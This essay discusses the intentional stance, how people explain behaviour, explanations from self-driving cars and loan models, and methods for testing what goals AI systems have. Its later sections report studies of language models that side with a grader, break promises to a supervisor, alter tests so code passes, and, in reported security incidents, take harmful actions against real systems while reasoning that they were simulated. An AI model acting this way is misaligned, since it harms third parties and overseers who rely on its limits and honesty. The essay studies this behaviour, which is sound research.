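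Taking the intentional stance doesn't by itself commit anyone to believing that the car has an inner mental life. Dennett applies the stance to clams and to thermostats, which turn off the boiler when they "believe" the room is warm enough. In the 1971 paper, he writes that calling something an intentional system does not imply that it really has beliefs and desires. Someone who speaks of the car's "information" and "goal specifications" instead of its beliefs and desires will make the same predictions. People can also switch between stances, treating a chess computer as a rational opponent during a game and as a physical object when it needs repair.

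Dennett's 1981 paper goes further and argues that anything this strategy predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes the stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about a system's real nature, which fits Dennett's earlier paper better. Even the stronger claim doesn't assume a hidden inner life, because Dennett thinks having beliefs consists only in being predictable in this way. Philosophers who think belief requires more will disagree, and whether a particular system has the goals people attribute to it is a separate question.

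### How people explain behaviour

The psychologist Bertram Malle studied how people explain behaviour in practice. In *People's Folk Theory of Behavior* (1997), he divides behaviour by whether it is intentional and whether others can observe it. The table adds examples from driving.

| | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|
| **Observable** | *Actions*, such as braking for a pedestrian | *Mere behaviours*, such as sneezing at the wheel |
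| **Unobservable** | *Intentional thoughts*, such as planning a route | *Experiences*, such as feeling startled |

When people wonder about others' behaviour, they wonder mostly about actions. In three novels and in college students' daily records of their thoughts, 67% of the behaviour that observers wondered about was intentional, and 74% was observable.

Malle and Joshua Knobe found that people call a behaviour intentional if the person wanted an outcome, believed the behaviour would lead to it, formed an intention to act, had the necessary skill, and was aware of acting. Skill matters because someone who tries to make a coin land on heads and succeeds by luck didn't do it intentionally. It is doubtful that the car is aware of acting, and therefore that it meets this everyday standard, but people may still explain its behaviour as if it did.

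People explain intentional behaviour by *reasons*, which are mainly the beliefs and desires that led the person to act. For example, they might say a driver braked because she wanted to avoid hitting a pedestrian and thought he was about to step into the road. People explain unintentional behaviour by *causes* that involve no decision, such as ice on the road. Malle asked one group of students to rate how intentional 20 behaviours were and another group to explain them. The ratings strongly predicted whether the explanations gave reasons or causes (r = 0.93).

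The type of explanation people are given also affects whether they judge behaviour to be intentional. When Malle gave people an ambiguous statement, such as "Anne drove above the speed limit", they judged the behaviour intentional if the statement came with a reason and unintentional if it came with a cause. The way a manufacturer explains a car's behaviour might therefore affect whether people see that behaviour as intentional.

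As Miller reports, Maartje de Graaf and Malle argue that because people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations that use the same concepts as explanations of human behaviour. The title of their 2017 paper, *How People Explain Action (and Autonomous Intelligent Systems Should Too)*, recommends that systems give such explanations. The recommendation needs further support, because an explanation people expect may be false. When people doubt someone's stated reasons, they check them against what they know about the person. Malle imagines Anne saying that she went to the kitchen to get water for Ben's plants, and Ben asking, "Since when do you care for my plants?" A passenger knows much less about an autonomous car, and so has less to check its stated reasons against.

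### An experiment with 14 driving scenarios

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested which explanations people give and prefer. They made 14 short animations of a blue car in traffic. In one, the car stops for pedestrians after turning a corner, and in another it brakes sharply when a ball rolls out from behind a truck.

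In the first study, 54 people each watched seven animations, learned where the blue car was going, and responded to four prompts about each animation:

- *Descriptive*: describe what the car did.
- *Teleological*: explain why it took these actions and not others to reach its goal.
- *Mechanistic*: explain how the scenario influenced it to take these actions.
- *Counterfactual*: describe changes to the scenario that would make it act differently.

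In the second study, 382 other people each watched one animation and rated 13 of the explanations written about it. The researchers excluded the descriptive answers, leaving 986 explanations with about five ratings each. Participants rated how satisfying, complete and detailed each explanation was on five-point scales, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a quality score. Participants also rated how much the explanation helped them judge when to trust the car, and how much it dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions.

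The table shows how much higher the ratings were for teleological and mechanistic prompts than for counterfactual ones. The figures are regression coefficients, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Prompt | Quality | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.14) | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08) |
| Teleological | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) |

These effects are small, and asking for a purpose worked no better than asking what had influenced the car. The evidence that people prefer explanations that give a purpose comes mostly from the ratings of content. Participants gave higher ratings for both quality and trust to explanations they saw as dealing with the car's goals, whichever prompt had produced them. How much an explanation dealt with goals predicted its quality ratings better than how much it dealt with other road users or with the road layout and traffic laws.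 However, the same people rated both content and quality, so someone who liked an explanation may have rated it highly on everything.

Most explanations (73%) also combined at least two types. One participant wrote that the car saw the crossing and slowed down, then stopped "for the pedestrians to cross". The results therefore give more support for including a purpose in an explanation than for leaving out the causes. Even when the prompt asked only for a description, 38% of the answers contained phrases such as "to let" or "in order to".

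Half of the people who wrote explanations read that the blue vehicle was a "self-driving car", and the rest read only that it was a "car". The wording made no detectable difference to the quality ratings (p = 0.44) or to how much the explanations seemed to deal with goals (p = 0.40). Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people are as willing to attribute goals to a self-driving car as to a human driver. That conclusion is reasonable for the people who wrote explanations, although the second group wasn't told that a person was driving. But the rating questions described the vehicle as a self-driving car, so the study doesn't show whether people would rate an explanation differently if they thought it was about a human driver.

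The low ratings for counterfactual explanations contrast with earlier results. In 2023, Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne showed people the decisions of a program that judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. Participants found it more satisfying to read that drinking 3 units would have kept the person under the limit than that drinking 5 units had put the person over it. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people understand such a simple program as a rule but treat a self-driving car as an agent. The low ratings may also be partly due to the counterfactual prompt, which asked people to change the scenario, while participants in the second study rated the answers as explanations of the car's actions.

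Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only people's opinions of the explanations, and that it is still unclear how far teleological explanations help people predict what a car will do. All their participants were in the United States, and most had years of driving experience, so the preference might not carry over to less familiar systems, such as those that route network traffic.

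### Two counterfactuals about the same stop

Suppose the car stops for pedestrians. Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish two counterfactual statements about this:

1. If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped.
2. If the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians.

The first counterfactual, "if not *C*, then not *E*", changes the cause, *C*, and states what would have happened to the effect, *E*. It describes how the car's behaviour depends on its surroundings. Engineers can test it by removing the pedestrians from a simulation and running the car's policy again. The second counterfactual changes the effect and states what would have followed. Engineers can test it by disabling the brakes in the simulation and checking whether the car hits anyone. They learn about speeds and distances from this test, and they don't need to know how the policy works.

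Either statement can be true without the other. If the car stops at every crossing, it would have stopped without the pedestrians, so the first statement is false, but the second is still true if someone would have been hurt had the car kept going. If the car stops for a shadow on an empty road, the first statement is true because the car would not have stopped without the shadow, but the second is false because nobody would have been hurt if it had kept going.

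The second statement suggests a purpose because it identifies the harm that stopping prevented, but an action can prevent harm without being done for that purpose. Gyevnar and colleagues write that the car stopped "because it computed that not stopping would have worse consequences". This may be true if the car has a planner that compares predicted outcomes. A network that turns camera images directly into brake commands might not compute the consequences of driving on, even though stopping saved the pedestrians.

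The counterfactual prompt was meant to produce statements of the first kind, but some participants wrote statements more like the second. One participant's statement that the car could have kept going, "maybe hitting the people walking", received an average quality rating of 2.13 out of 5. So the low ratings for that prompt don't apply only to statements of the form "if not *C*, then not *E*".

### Explanations from a goal tree

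A *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent is a program that stores its beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues) shows how such a program can generate explanations of its actions from the information it uses to choose them.

Winikoff and colleagues' agents use a *goal tree*, in which the main goal branches into subgoals and finally into actions. For some goals, the agent must complete every branch below. For others, it chooses between branches, each with a condition that must hold before the agent can choose it. The program also stores preferences between these options, called *valuings*, which Malle counts as a third type of reason alongside beliefs and desires.

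Their example is Jo, a visiting academic who wants coffee. The kitchen has free but bad coffee, which requires a staff card. Ann has good free coffee in her office, but Jo can get it only if she is in. A nearby shop sells very good coffee. Suppose that a card is available, Ann is out, and Jo has money and goes to the shop. To explain this choice, the program finds it in the tree and collects three things:

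1. The condition of the chosen option: Jo had money.
2. The conditions that ruled out other options: Ann was not in her office.
3. The preference over any option that was still available: Jo prefers the shop's coffee to the kitchen's.

The program can add to its explanation the goal, a later step that the action prepared for ("I needed to pay in order to get coffee"), or an earlier attempt that failed. If Ann left just before Jo arrived, the explanation would include the fact that Jo had tried Ann's office first.

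A car could use the same method if its designers gave it a goal tree. To avoid the merging vehicle, it might have three options: slow down gently if the gap is long enough, change lanes if the next lane is free, or brake hard. If the next lane was occupied, the program would report that the gap was too short for gentle braking and there was no room to change lanes, but the car could still brake hard. If the lane was free, it would report a preference for braking over changing lanes.

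Such an explanation can be faithful because it cites the conditions and preferences the program used to select the action. Like MYCIN's reasoning traces, it doesn't show why the designers chose those preferences. The program may also get its beliefs from a neural network. If the network mistakes a shadow for a vehicle, the program will accurately report that it believed a vehicle was ahead, but it can't explain where that belief came from.

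Winikoff and colleagues tested these explanations with two surveys. In the first, 109 people ranked five explanations of Jo's behaviour. The two that ranked highest overall both included preferences. One included a specific comparison, such as "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop". The other combined a general claim that this was the best coffee available with a relevant belief, such as having no money. In the second survey, about a software assistant, including preferences was again most strongly associated with a higher ranking. Participants did not favour explanations that cited later steps.

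A learned policy can't produce explanations in this way because it contains no list of options, conditions or preferences to report. If it gives emergency braking a probability of 0.97, we can't tell from that number whether it gave changing lanes a low probability because the next lane was occupied or for some other reason. The network may contain something that works like a goal, but researchers would have to find it.

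Montese infers goals from observed behaviour instead, using *intention-aware policy graphs*. Researchers divide driving into a limited number of situations and record how often the car takes each action and what happens next. They also specify the desires the car might have, such as letting a pedestrian cross. The car's "intention" to fulfil a desire is the total probability, over all sequences of actions, that it will do so from its current situation. If the car's intention to avoid collisions is high, and braking fulfils that desire, the method gives avoiding collisions as the reason for the stop.

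This number combines what the car chooses with what its surroundings allow. Suppose the car brakes hard with a probability of 0.9, and hard braking leads to a safe stop with a probability of 0.8. The intention to stop safely is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A car that braked less often (0.8) on a road with better grip (0.9) would have the same score. Montese is therefore adding a *potential intention*, the highest score the car could reach if it could choose all of its actions. If hard braking is the best option, this is 0.8 for the first car and 0.9 for the second, so the first comes closer to doing everything it can to stop safely. However, the method considers only the desires that researchers have specified, so it can't discover other goals.

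### Whether talk of goals credits machines with minds

Critics often object that these explanations encourage people to think machines have minds. People might then trust a machine too much or blame it for its makers' mistakes. Gyevnar and colleagues raise this concern about their own recommendation. After an accident, a company could describe the car's actions as if a person had taken them, drawing attention away from the people who designed the car.

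A 2021 study by Upol Ehsan and colleagues, cited in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022), found that explanations led people to attribute human-like mental abilities to AI. Both computer science students specialising in AI and people without that training did this. The effect was stronger for explanations in natural language, and weaker but still present when explanations included no justification for the AI's decisions.

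Freire and colleagues review a study in which people who attributed more knowledge, memory and reasoning to ChatGPT were more likely to take its advice, while those who attributed more feelings to it were slightly less likely to. This suggests that different beliefs about a machine's mind affect trust differently, but the study found only correlations. Petersen and Almor provide more direct evidence by comparing descriptions of AI systems as agents with descriptions of them as instruments. The wording affected how people divided responsibility for harm between a system and its creators.

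Dennett replies that the intentional stance is "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing". It attributes only rationality, perception and action to a system, and none of the feelings or weaknesses peculiar to humans. This is a good defence of what a careful speaker means, but a passenger who hears that the car "wanted" to stop may take the word to imply much more.

Jacovi and colleagues argue that people will attribute mental states to AI whether or not it has them, so explanations must account for this. Designers can adapt the system to what people expect of it, tell people what it can really do, or try to remove the impression of a mind. If an explanation leaves out what the system represented about its surroundings, people may guess it wrongly.

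In one example, a self-driving car crashes into a wall after driving at 50 km/h where the limit was 20. Debris on its camera had made it misread the speed sign as 50, and a bump it hadn't detected then threw it off the road. Someone who hears only that the car was speeding might conclude that it ignores speed limits. If they also learn that it misread the sign, they can work out that it would probably have obeyed a sign it read correctly. Saying that the car "believed" the limit was 50 conveys this briefly, but so does saying that it "classified the sign as 50".

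Explanations can also give a purpose without using mental terms. Malle points out that people can explain why Anne waters her plants by saying "because she wants them to grow faster" or simply "so they grow faster". "The car stopped to let the pedestrians cross" gives a purpose without saying that the car wanted anything. Freire and colleagues accept mental terms as shorthand if the speaker makes clear that the terms describe how a system functions and not what it experiences. Gyevnar and colleagues did not compare the two wordings, so their results don't show whether people would find the plainer one as satisfying. The plainer wording is still a claim that the car stopped for the pedestrians, and it is false if the car would have stopped at an empty crossing too.

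## Testing whether a system has the goals attributed to it

One emergency stop fits many combinations of belief and goal. Suppose three cars all brake hard for a merging vehicle:

- The first has the goal of avoiding collisions, and believes that a vehicle is 20 metres ahead.
- The second has the goal of sparing its passengers a jolt, and believes that a collision would jolt them more than braking.
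- The third has the goal of scoring well on the manufacturer's test software, and believes that the software is running and penalises collisions.

Nobody could tell these cars apart in ordinary traffic, but they would differ in unusual cases. The second might accept a light bump if it was gentler than a hard stop, and the third might drive differently if it believed the test software was off. To find out which car we have, we need to see how it behaves in such cases and know what it believes about them.

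### Why the problem is worse for language models

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets us predict the third. With animals, we can watch the actions and usually guess the desires, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations, so only the beliefs are left to infer. With a language model, researchers are often unsure of both the beliefs and the desires. "Reducing the training error" is a poor guess at what a model wants, for the same reason that "maximising genetic fitness" is a poor guess at what a dog wants. Selection for genetic fitness shaped the dog, but the dog doesn't think about genetic fitness.

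A model's apparent beliefs also change with the prompt. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept to this identity under most questioning, and they conclude that the prompt had really changed its belief. When they instead put Gemini in scenarios that it rated as implausible, it almost always returned to its own identity once told to stop role-playing. Anyone testing whether a model lies has to work out whether the prompt has changed what it believes, led it to role-play or led it to hide its beliefs.

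Another difficulty is that a chatbot does little except produce text. We can catch a person in a lie when their actions contradict their words. A chatbot that contradicts itself has only produced two statements, and it isn't obvious which reflects its belief. Models that act through software tools provide better evidence, though their behaviour also has more possible explanations.

Researchers have one advantage over people who study animals, because they can put a model in thousands of slightly different situations. Smith and colleagues illustrate the kind of test they want with a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, the second, simpler explanation is more likely.

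Even good tests may not determine exactly what a person or system believes. Someone who says they left their keycard at home may believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere at home, and there may be no fact about which of these they believe. This vagueness is harmless for most purposes, but it is more serious if we can't tell whether a self-driving car is trying to avoid collisions or to pass a test.

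### Intention-aware policy graphs

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, introduced the method that Montese applies to cars. They designed it for investigators who can only watch a system, without access to its weights or the rewards that trained it. From the recorded actions, the investigator estimates the probability that the system takes action *a* in state *s* and ends up in state *s′*:

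P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a).

The first factor describes the system's choices, and the second describes how its surroundings respond. A desire is to take a particular action in a particular set of states, such as driving on once the lane is clear. The intention is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that lead to taking that action in one of those states.

Suppose observers record 200 occasions on which a vehicle merges close in front of the car. The car brakes hard on 180 of them and reaches safety on 171 of those. On the other 20 it does something else, and reaches safety on only 4. If the car always drives on once it is safe, its intention to get through safely is

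(0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.855 + 0.02 = 0.875.

The best choice available is to brake hard every time, which would give 0.95, which is the car's potential intention. The car falls short of certainty by 0.125, of which 0.05 is due to the road and the other driver and 0.075 to its own choices.

The method can be applied to systems that don't plan ahead or behave rationally, but it assumes that the chosen states capture everything relevant, including anything from earlier in the journey, and that each state is observed often enough. In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025), Montese and colleagues used 830 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each, or only about four and a half hours of driving, so rare events such as emergency stops may not appear often enough for reliable estimates.

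Above all, the investigator has to list the right desires. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues provide a partial check. If no listed desire scores highly in some group of states, the investigator can examine those states and propose another. This helps to find missing desires, but not to detect a wrong one that scores well. Suppose that whenever the car gets through safely, the other driver also gets into the lane. "Avoid a collision" and "let the other driver in" would then both score 0.875, and more observations of the same kind wouldn't show which desire the car has.

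A high score also doesn't show that something has a goal. A ball on a slope has no goal, yet it reaches the bottom nearly every time. Under the name of intention, the method measures how reliably behaviour leads to an outcome, which is evidence of a goal but not the same as having one.

### Formal definitions of agents, intention and goal-directedness

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. This excludes a ball rolling downhill, which would roll whatever the consequences. A self-driving car would have learned to do something other than brake if braking had made collisions more likely during training, so the car counts as an agent when considered together with its training. Once its weights are fixed, the car might keep braking even if braking began to make collisions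 more likely. Kenton and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, experiments that change parts of a system can identify which variables are an agent's decisions and which are its goals.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward and colleagues, 2024) defines intention so that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good were that outcome guaranteed anyway. For example, a car might brake to avoid a collision. If it could not collide with anything, keeping its speed would be just as good, so it intends to avoid the collision. Braking also wears down the tyres, but if they were going to wear down anyway, braking would still be better than keeping speed, so the wear is a side effect. Ward and colleagues used this definition to infer the intentions of reinforcement learning systems and language models from their behaviour.

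Engineers could separate the two desires that the policy graph could not by simulating a vehicle that cannot be hit and checking whether the car still brakes for it. The result is informative only if the car's policy registers that a collision is impossible, because otherwise the car will brake as before, whatever its goal. The engineers therefore need to control what the policy registers about the risk of collision.

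*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a proposed goal helps to predict a system's choices. It compares the best prediction from a model that pursues the goal, more or less consistently, with a prediction that every option is equally likely. If the car has two options and brakes hard 90% of the time, the score for safety is

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits,

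out of a maximum of 1. A car that braked half the time would score 0. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system also scores 0 for any outcome it cannot influence. But someone still has to propose the goals, or a set of goals to search. "Let the other driver in" would again score the same as safety if the two always occurred together.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) proposes a qualitative criterion, by which a system is an intentional agent if we have good explanatory reasons to view it as one. For free will, he also requires that the system's beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. We could test this by changing a belief, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

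### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores a model's outputs. The model may learn to do what its developers intend or, like the third car, to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the degree that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

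The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented the grader's preferences as fact. The documents described what the grader and others wanted but never how an AI behaved, so the models had no example to copy. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might not believe them, or might recognise that it was being tested.

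Their first version changed one belief at a time, and it failed. One model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. The improved version therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers one style and users prefer the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If *R* is how often a copy uses the first style, then

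gap = R(grader prefers it, users don't) − R(users prefer it, grader doesn't).

A positive gap means the model's behavior favors the grader's position. The researchers used log-odds instead of raw rates for most results, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further.

To check the method, they trained three models, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had learned to please. It also did so on three other sets of tasks, except that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing preference for the grader. They may be right, but the result also shows that the method can miss a goal researchers deliberately tried to instil.

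They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more. Comparisons between other parties changed much less. If later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, those comparisons should have changed too.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed it to complete its task. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other said the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

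| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the model's belief about what the grader rewarded multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early version and about 68 for the late one. The late version broke its promise about as often before it learned from any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewarded completion. The difference therefore came from the opposite documents, which stopped it from breaking promises. A task that tempted the model to falsify reports showed the same pattern.

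The method also measured larger gaps after training that should increase reward-seeking. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to cheat by altering the tests for its code. On one coding style, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a similar version of Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

These experiments are better evidence about a model's goals than observation alone, because they change one of the model's beliefs and measure the effect. But they don't show why a model sides with the grader. It might value approval for its own sake, or want approval as a way to avoid being modified. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking, although models with these different motives might behave very differently when nobody is grading them.

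A small gap is also hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues warn that researchers can't assume a model believes what such documents state. The early version of o3 might have cared less about the grader, or it might have believed the documents less strongly. Højmark and colleagues examined several such explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the trend. But their evidence of an increase during training comes from one run, and they tested mostly short, simple tasks.

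### Models that were told they were in a simulation

A set of security incidents raised the same problem outside a planned experiment. During cybersecurity exercises, a configuration error let several Claude models reach the internet, although their instructions said they had no access. The models then took harmful actions against real systems. One explanation is that they falsely believed the systems were part of a simulation and would otherwise have stopped. The other is that they were reckless and would have pursued the task despite signs that they might be doing real harm.

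In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, favoured the first explanation because the models regularly described the internet as simulated in their reasoning. After a longer investigation, it revised this view in September and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their own beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

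The most useful tests replayed the incidents from a chosen point with altered evidence. If a false belief explained the behavior, correcting that belief should have stopped the behavior.

| Model | Belief it stated | What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The systems were simulated | Signs that they were real | No significant change in its actions |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The systems were simulated | An unambiguous statement that the system was real | It always abandoned its original route |
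| Internal research model | The systems were simulated | A statement in its own reasoning that they were real | It stopped in 100% of replays, up from 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was real but part of the exercise | A record showing a long-established business | It acted on the target in 67% of replays, down from 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was real but part of the exercise | A notice that access was not permitted | It acted on the target in 23% of replays, down from 69% |

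A false belief about permission, not about reality, is a good explanation for much of what Claude Opus 4.7 did. The model was also careless, since the question of whether it had permission came up in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays.

The case of Claude Mythos 5 is more troubling. At one point in the replays, signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of harmful actions stayed at about 45%. A false belief can't fully explain conduct that continues when the model recognises that the belief may be false. The belief still mattered, because an unambiguous correction stopped the original plan, although in 22% of the replays with that correction the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The results fit a model that carries on unless it is certain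 that the harm is real, which is reckless even if the model was sincere in describing the systems as simulated.

Mythos 5's false belief that the systems were not real also needs explaining. When separate copies of the model saw the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, they judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly recognised that the evidence came from real systems only about 1% of the time. This is a problem for the intentional stance, which starts from what an agent ought to believe in its situation. The evidence should have led Mythos 5 to believe that the systems were real, but working on the task seems to have affected how it read the evidence. We can't infer such a model's goal by assuming that its beliefs follow the evidence, because the goal may have distorted the beliefs.

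Beliefs and goals may not explain some of the conduct very well. When the researchers inserted a reminder to stay within the task's limits, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. The model had the same information in both cases. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model keeps acting in a certain way largely because it has already been doing so.

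These tests have weaknesses. The replays began from records that already contained harmful or questionable actions, which may have encouraged more of them. The researchers also relied heavily on language models to classify the results, and sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Anthropic was assessing its own models, though it has arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

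### Reading beliefs and goals inside a model

If behaviour leaves the question open, researchers can try to find beliefs and goals inside the model. David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should interpret a system's internal workings in terms of attitudes to *propositions*, which are claims that can be true or false. For example, the car might believe that the lane is blocked and want the passengers to arrive safely. The main challenge he sets for the field is *thought logging*, which means building a system that records all of an AI's relevant beliefs, desires and other attitudes over time. A reliable log would distinguish a car that aims to avoid collisions from one that aims to pass a test.

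Current methods can't produce such a log. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect something in a model's internal activity, such as whether the model represents a statement as true. It finds only what researchers think to look for, much as a policy graph covers only the desires they list. The features used in circuit studies often stand for single concepts, such as Texas. An active "obstacle" feature doesn't show whether the car believes there is an obstacle, is checking for one or is trying to avoid one. A chain of thought contains whole propositions, but it may leave out what influenced the model.

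Smith and colleagues also object to the idea itself. They adopt Dennett's view of belief, on which a system may have beliefs without a separate internal state for each one. Their extreme case is a program that looks up its answers in an enormous table. Its behaviour might look like strategic deception, but the table would contain no pattern for a probe to find. Chalmers's project depends on real models having more orderly internals than this. That is plausible for networks that generalise well, but researchers have to check it for each kind of belief.

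A more practical objection is that a method for reading a model's beliefs needs testing on cases where we already know what the model believes. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have the clear examples they need to test a detector of strategic deception. To label a model as deceptive, researchers have to judge its beliefs and goals, which the detector was supposed to reveal.

The Mythos 5 investigation shows how hard such readings are to interpret. Anthropic used a tool called a natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's internal activity in words. Mythos 5 referred explicitly to a simulation at 234 of its actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the tool's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. The model may have had doubts that it didn't put into words. But the descriptions can contain invented details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.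 Some descriptions of the model's later answers to questions included phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". These phrases might reveal a hidden motive or only describe the argument the model was writing.

Researchers can test such an interpretation by changing the system's internal state, as with the circuit for the capital of Texas. Højmark and colleagues cite work on another model, Claude Fable 5, in which Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader. Suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. This is good evidence that the representation affected what the model did, but weaker evidence that the model wanted the grader's approval. A model that used the grader's likely response only as a clue to what its developers wanted could have reacted the same way.

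## Justification: whether the reasons for a decision were good ones

Investigators who know what led a system to a decision still have to ask whether it was a good reason for the decision. The word "reason" can mean whatever brought a decision about (a *causal* reason) or a fact that counts in favour of it (a *normative* reason), and only normative reasons can justify a decision.

*Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies* (Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between causal and normative explanations with a system that recommends insulin. "The insulin caused the patient's glucose levels to go down" is a causal explanation. A normative explanation would be that insulin was the right treatment because simpler ones had failed and it was likely to keep the patient alive.

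### A loan refused because of a postcode

Suppose a bank's model refuses a woman a loan. Engineers rerun her application with a different postcode and the model approves it, so the postcode made the difference. This causal explanation is true, and it gives her grounds for complaint. Even if borrowers in her district default more often than average, refusing her on that basis penalises her for her neighbours' defaults. In some cities, postcode also correlates closely with ethnicity.

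Her income might still be a good reason to refuse the loan. If the repayments would take half of it, a careful loan officer would have refused her too, so the bank would have made a defensible decision for a bad reason. A letter citing her income would be plausible but unfaithful, so she might find a better-paid job, reapply and be refused again.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use the philosophers' term *motivating reason* for a consideration that the agent thinks counts in favour of an action, whether or not it does. For example, someone's mistaken belief that spinach is a good source of iron can explain why they eat it. Baum and colleagues apply the term to machines without assuming that a machine is aware of anything. A system's motivating reasons are the pieces of information that play a certain role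 in determining its output. In this sense the postcode was the model's motivating reason, and the applicant is complaining that it was not a good reason.

### Tracing the reasons back to people

McDermid and colleagues insist that explanation methods don't justify decisions, and the way a feature gets its weight shows why. The postcode matters to the bank's model because it helped the model make accurate predictions during training. That explains the weight, but it doesn't show that the bank was entitled to use postcodes. To find out whether it was, one has to ask the people who chose the past loans to train on, the features to include and the outcome to predict.

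They also decided how to balance one kind of error against another. Suppose the model gives an applicant a probability *p* = 12% of defaulting. If the bank earns €500 on each loan that borrowers repay and loses €5,000 on each default, it breaks even when

500(1 − p) = 5,000p,

which gives p ≈ 9%, so the bank refuses her. If it also assigned a cost of €400 to turning away a reliable borrower, the break-even point would come from 900(1 − p) = 5,000p, or p ≈ 15%, and she would get the loan. The model and its prediction are the same in both cases. A feature ranking for the 12% can't show which cut-off is fair.

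The same kind of choice affects the braking car. McDermid and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars may accept many false alarms to miss fewer pedestrians. Braking for a shadow could therefore be a mistake that follows from a justified policy. Porter and colleagues argue similarly that if engineers fitted automatic emergency braking for good reasons that the people affected could not reasonably reject, it would be unfair to blame the engineers morally for a rare injury. The law may still make them or their employer pay, since strict liability doesn't depend on fault.

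Porter and colleagues also warn that people may use the output of explanation methods to avoid the normative question. A bank could send a detailed chart of feature weights to everyone who asks why their postcode should count at all. The chart would still be useful, because people need to know that the bank uses postcodes before they can argue about whether it should.

### What a human decision-maker needs to know

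Many organisations keep a person "in the loop", meaning that a system recommends and the person decides. Baum and colleagues argue that this person often needs the system's reasons to be morally responsible for the decision. In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, uses a system to rank job applicants. It ranks April, a Black woman, below the top three, and Herbert rejects her.

The argument begins with the claim that if the rejection was discriminatory, it should be possible to hold someone responsible, because potential blame encourages people to take care and because April should be able to demand an apology from someone. The developers may not be suitable targets, since they may have been unable to foresee this output or may have built the least biased system possible. That leaves Herbert, but people are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to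 know what they are doing. Someone who turns on a light and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour is not responsible for the electrocution. Similarly, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but without the system's reasons he can't know whether he is discriminating against her.

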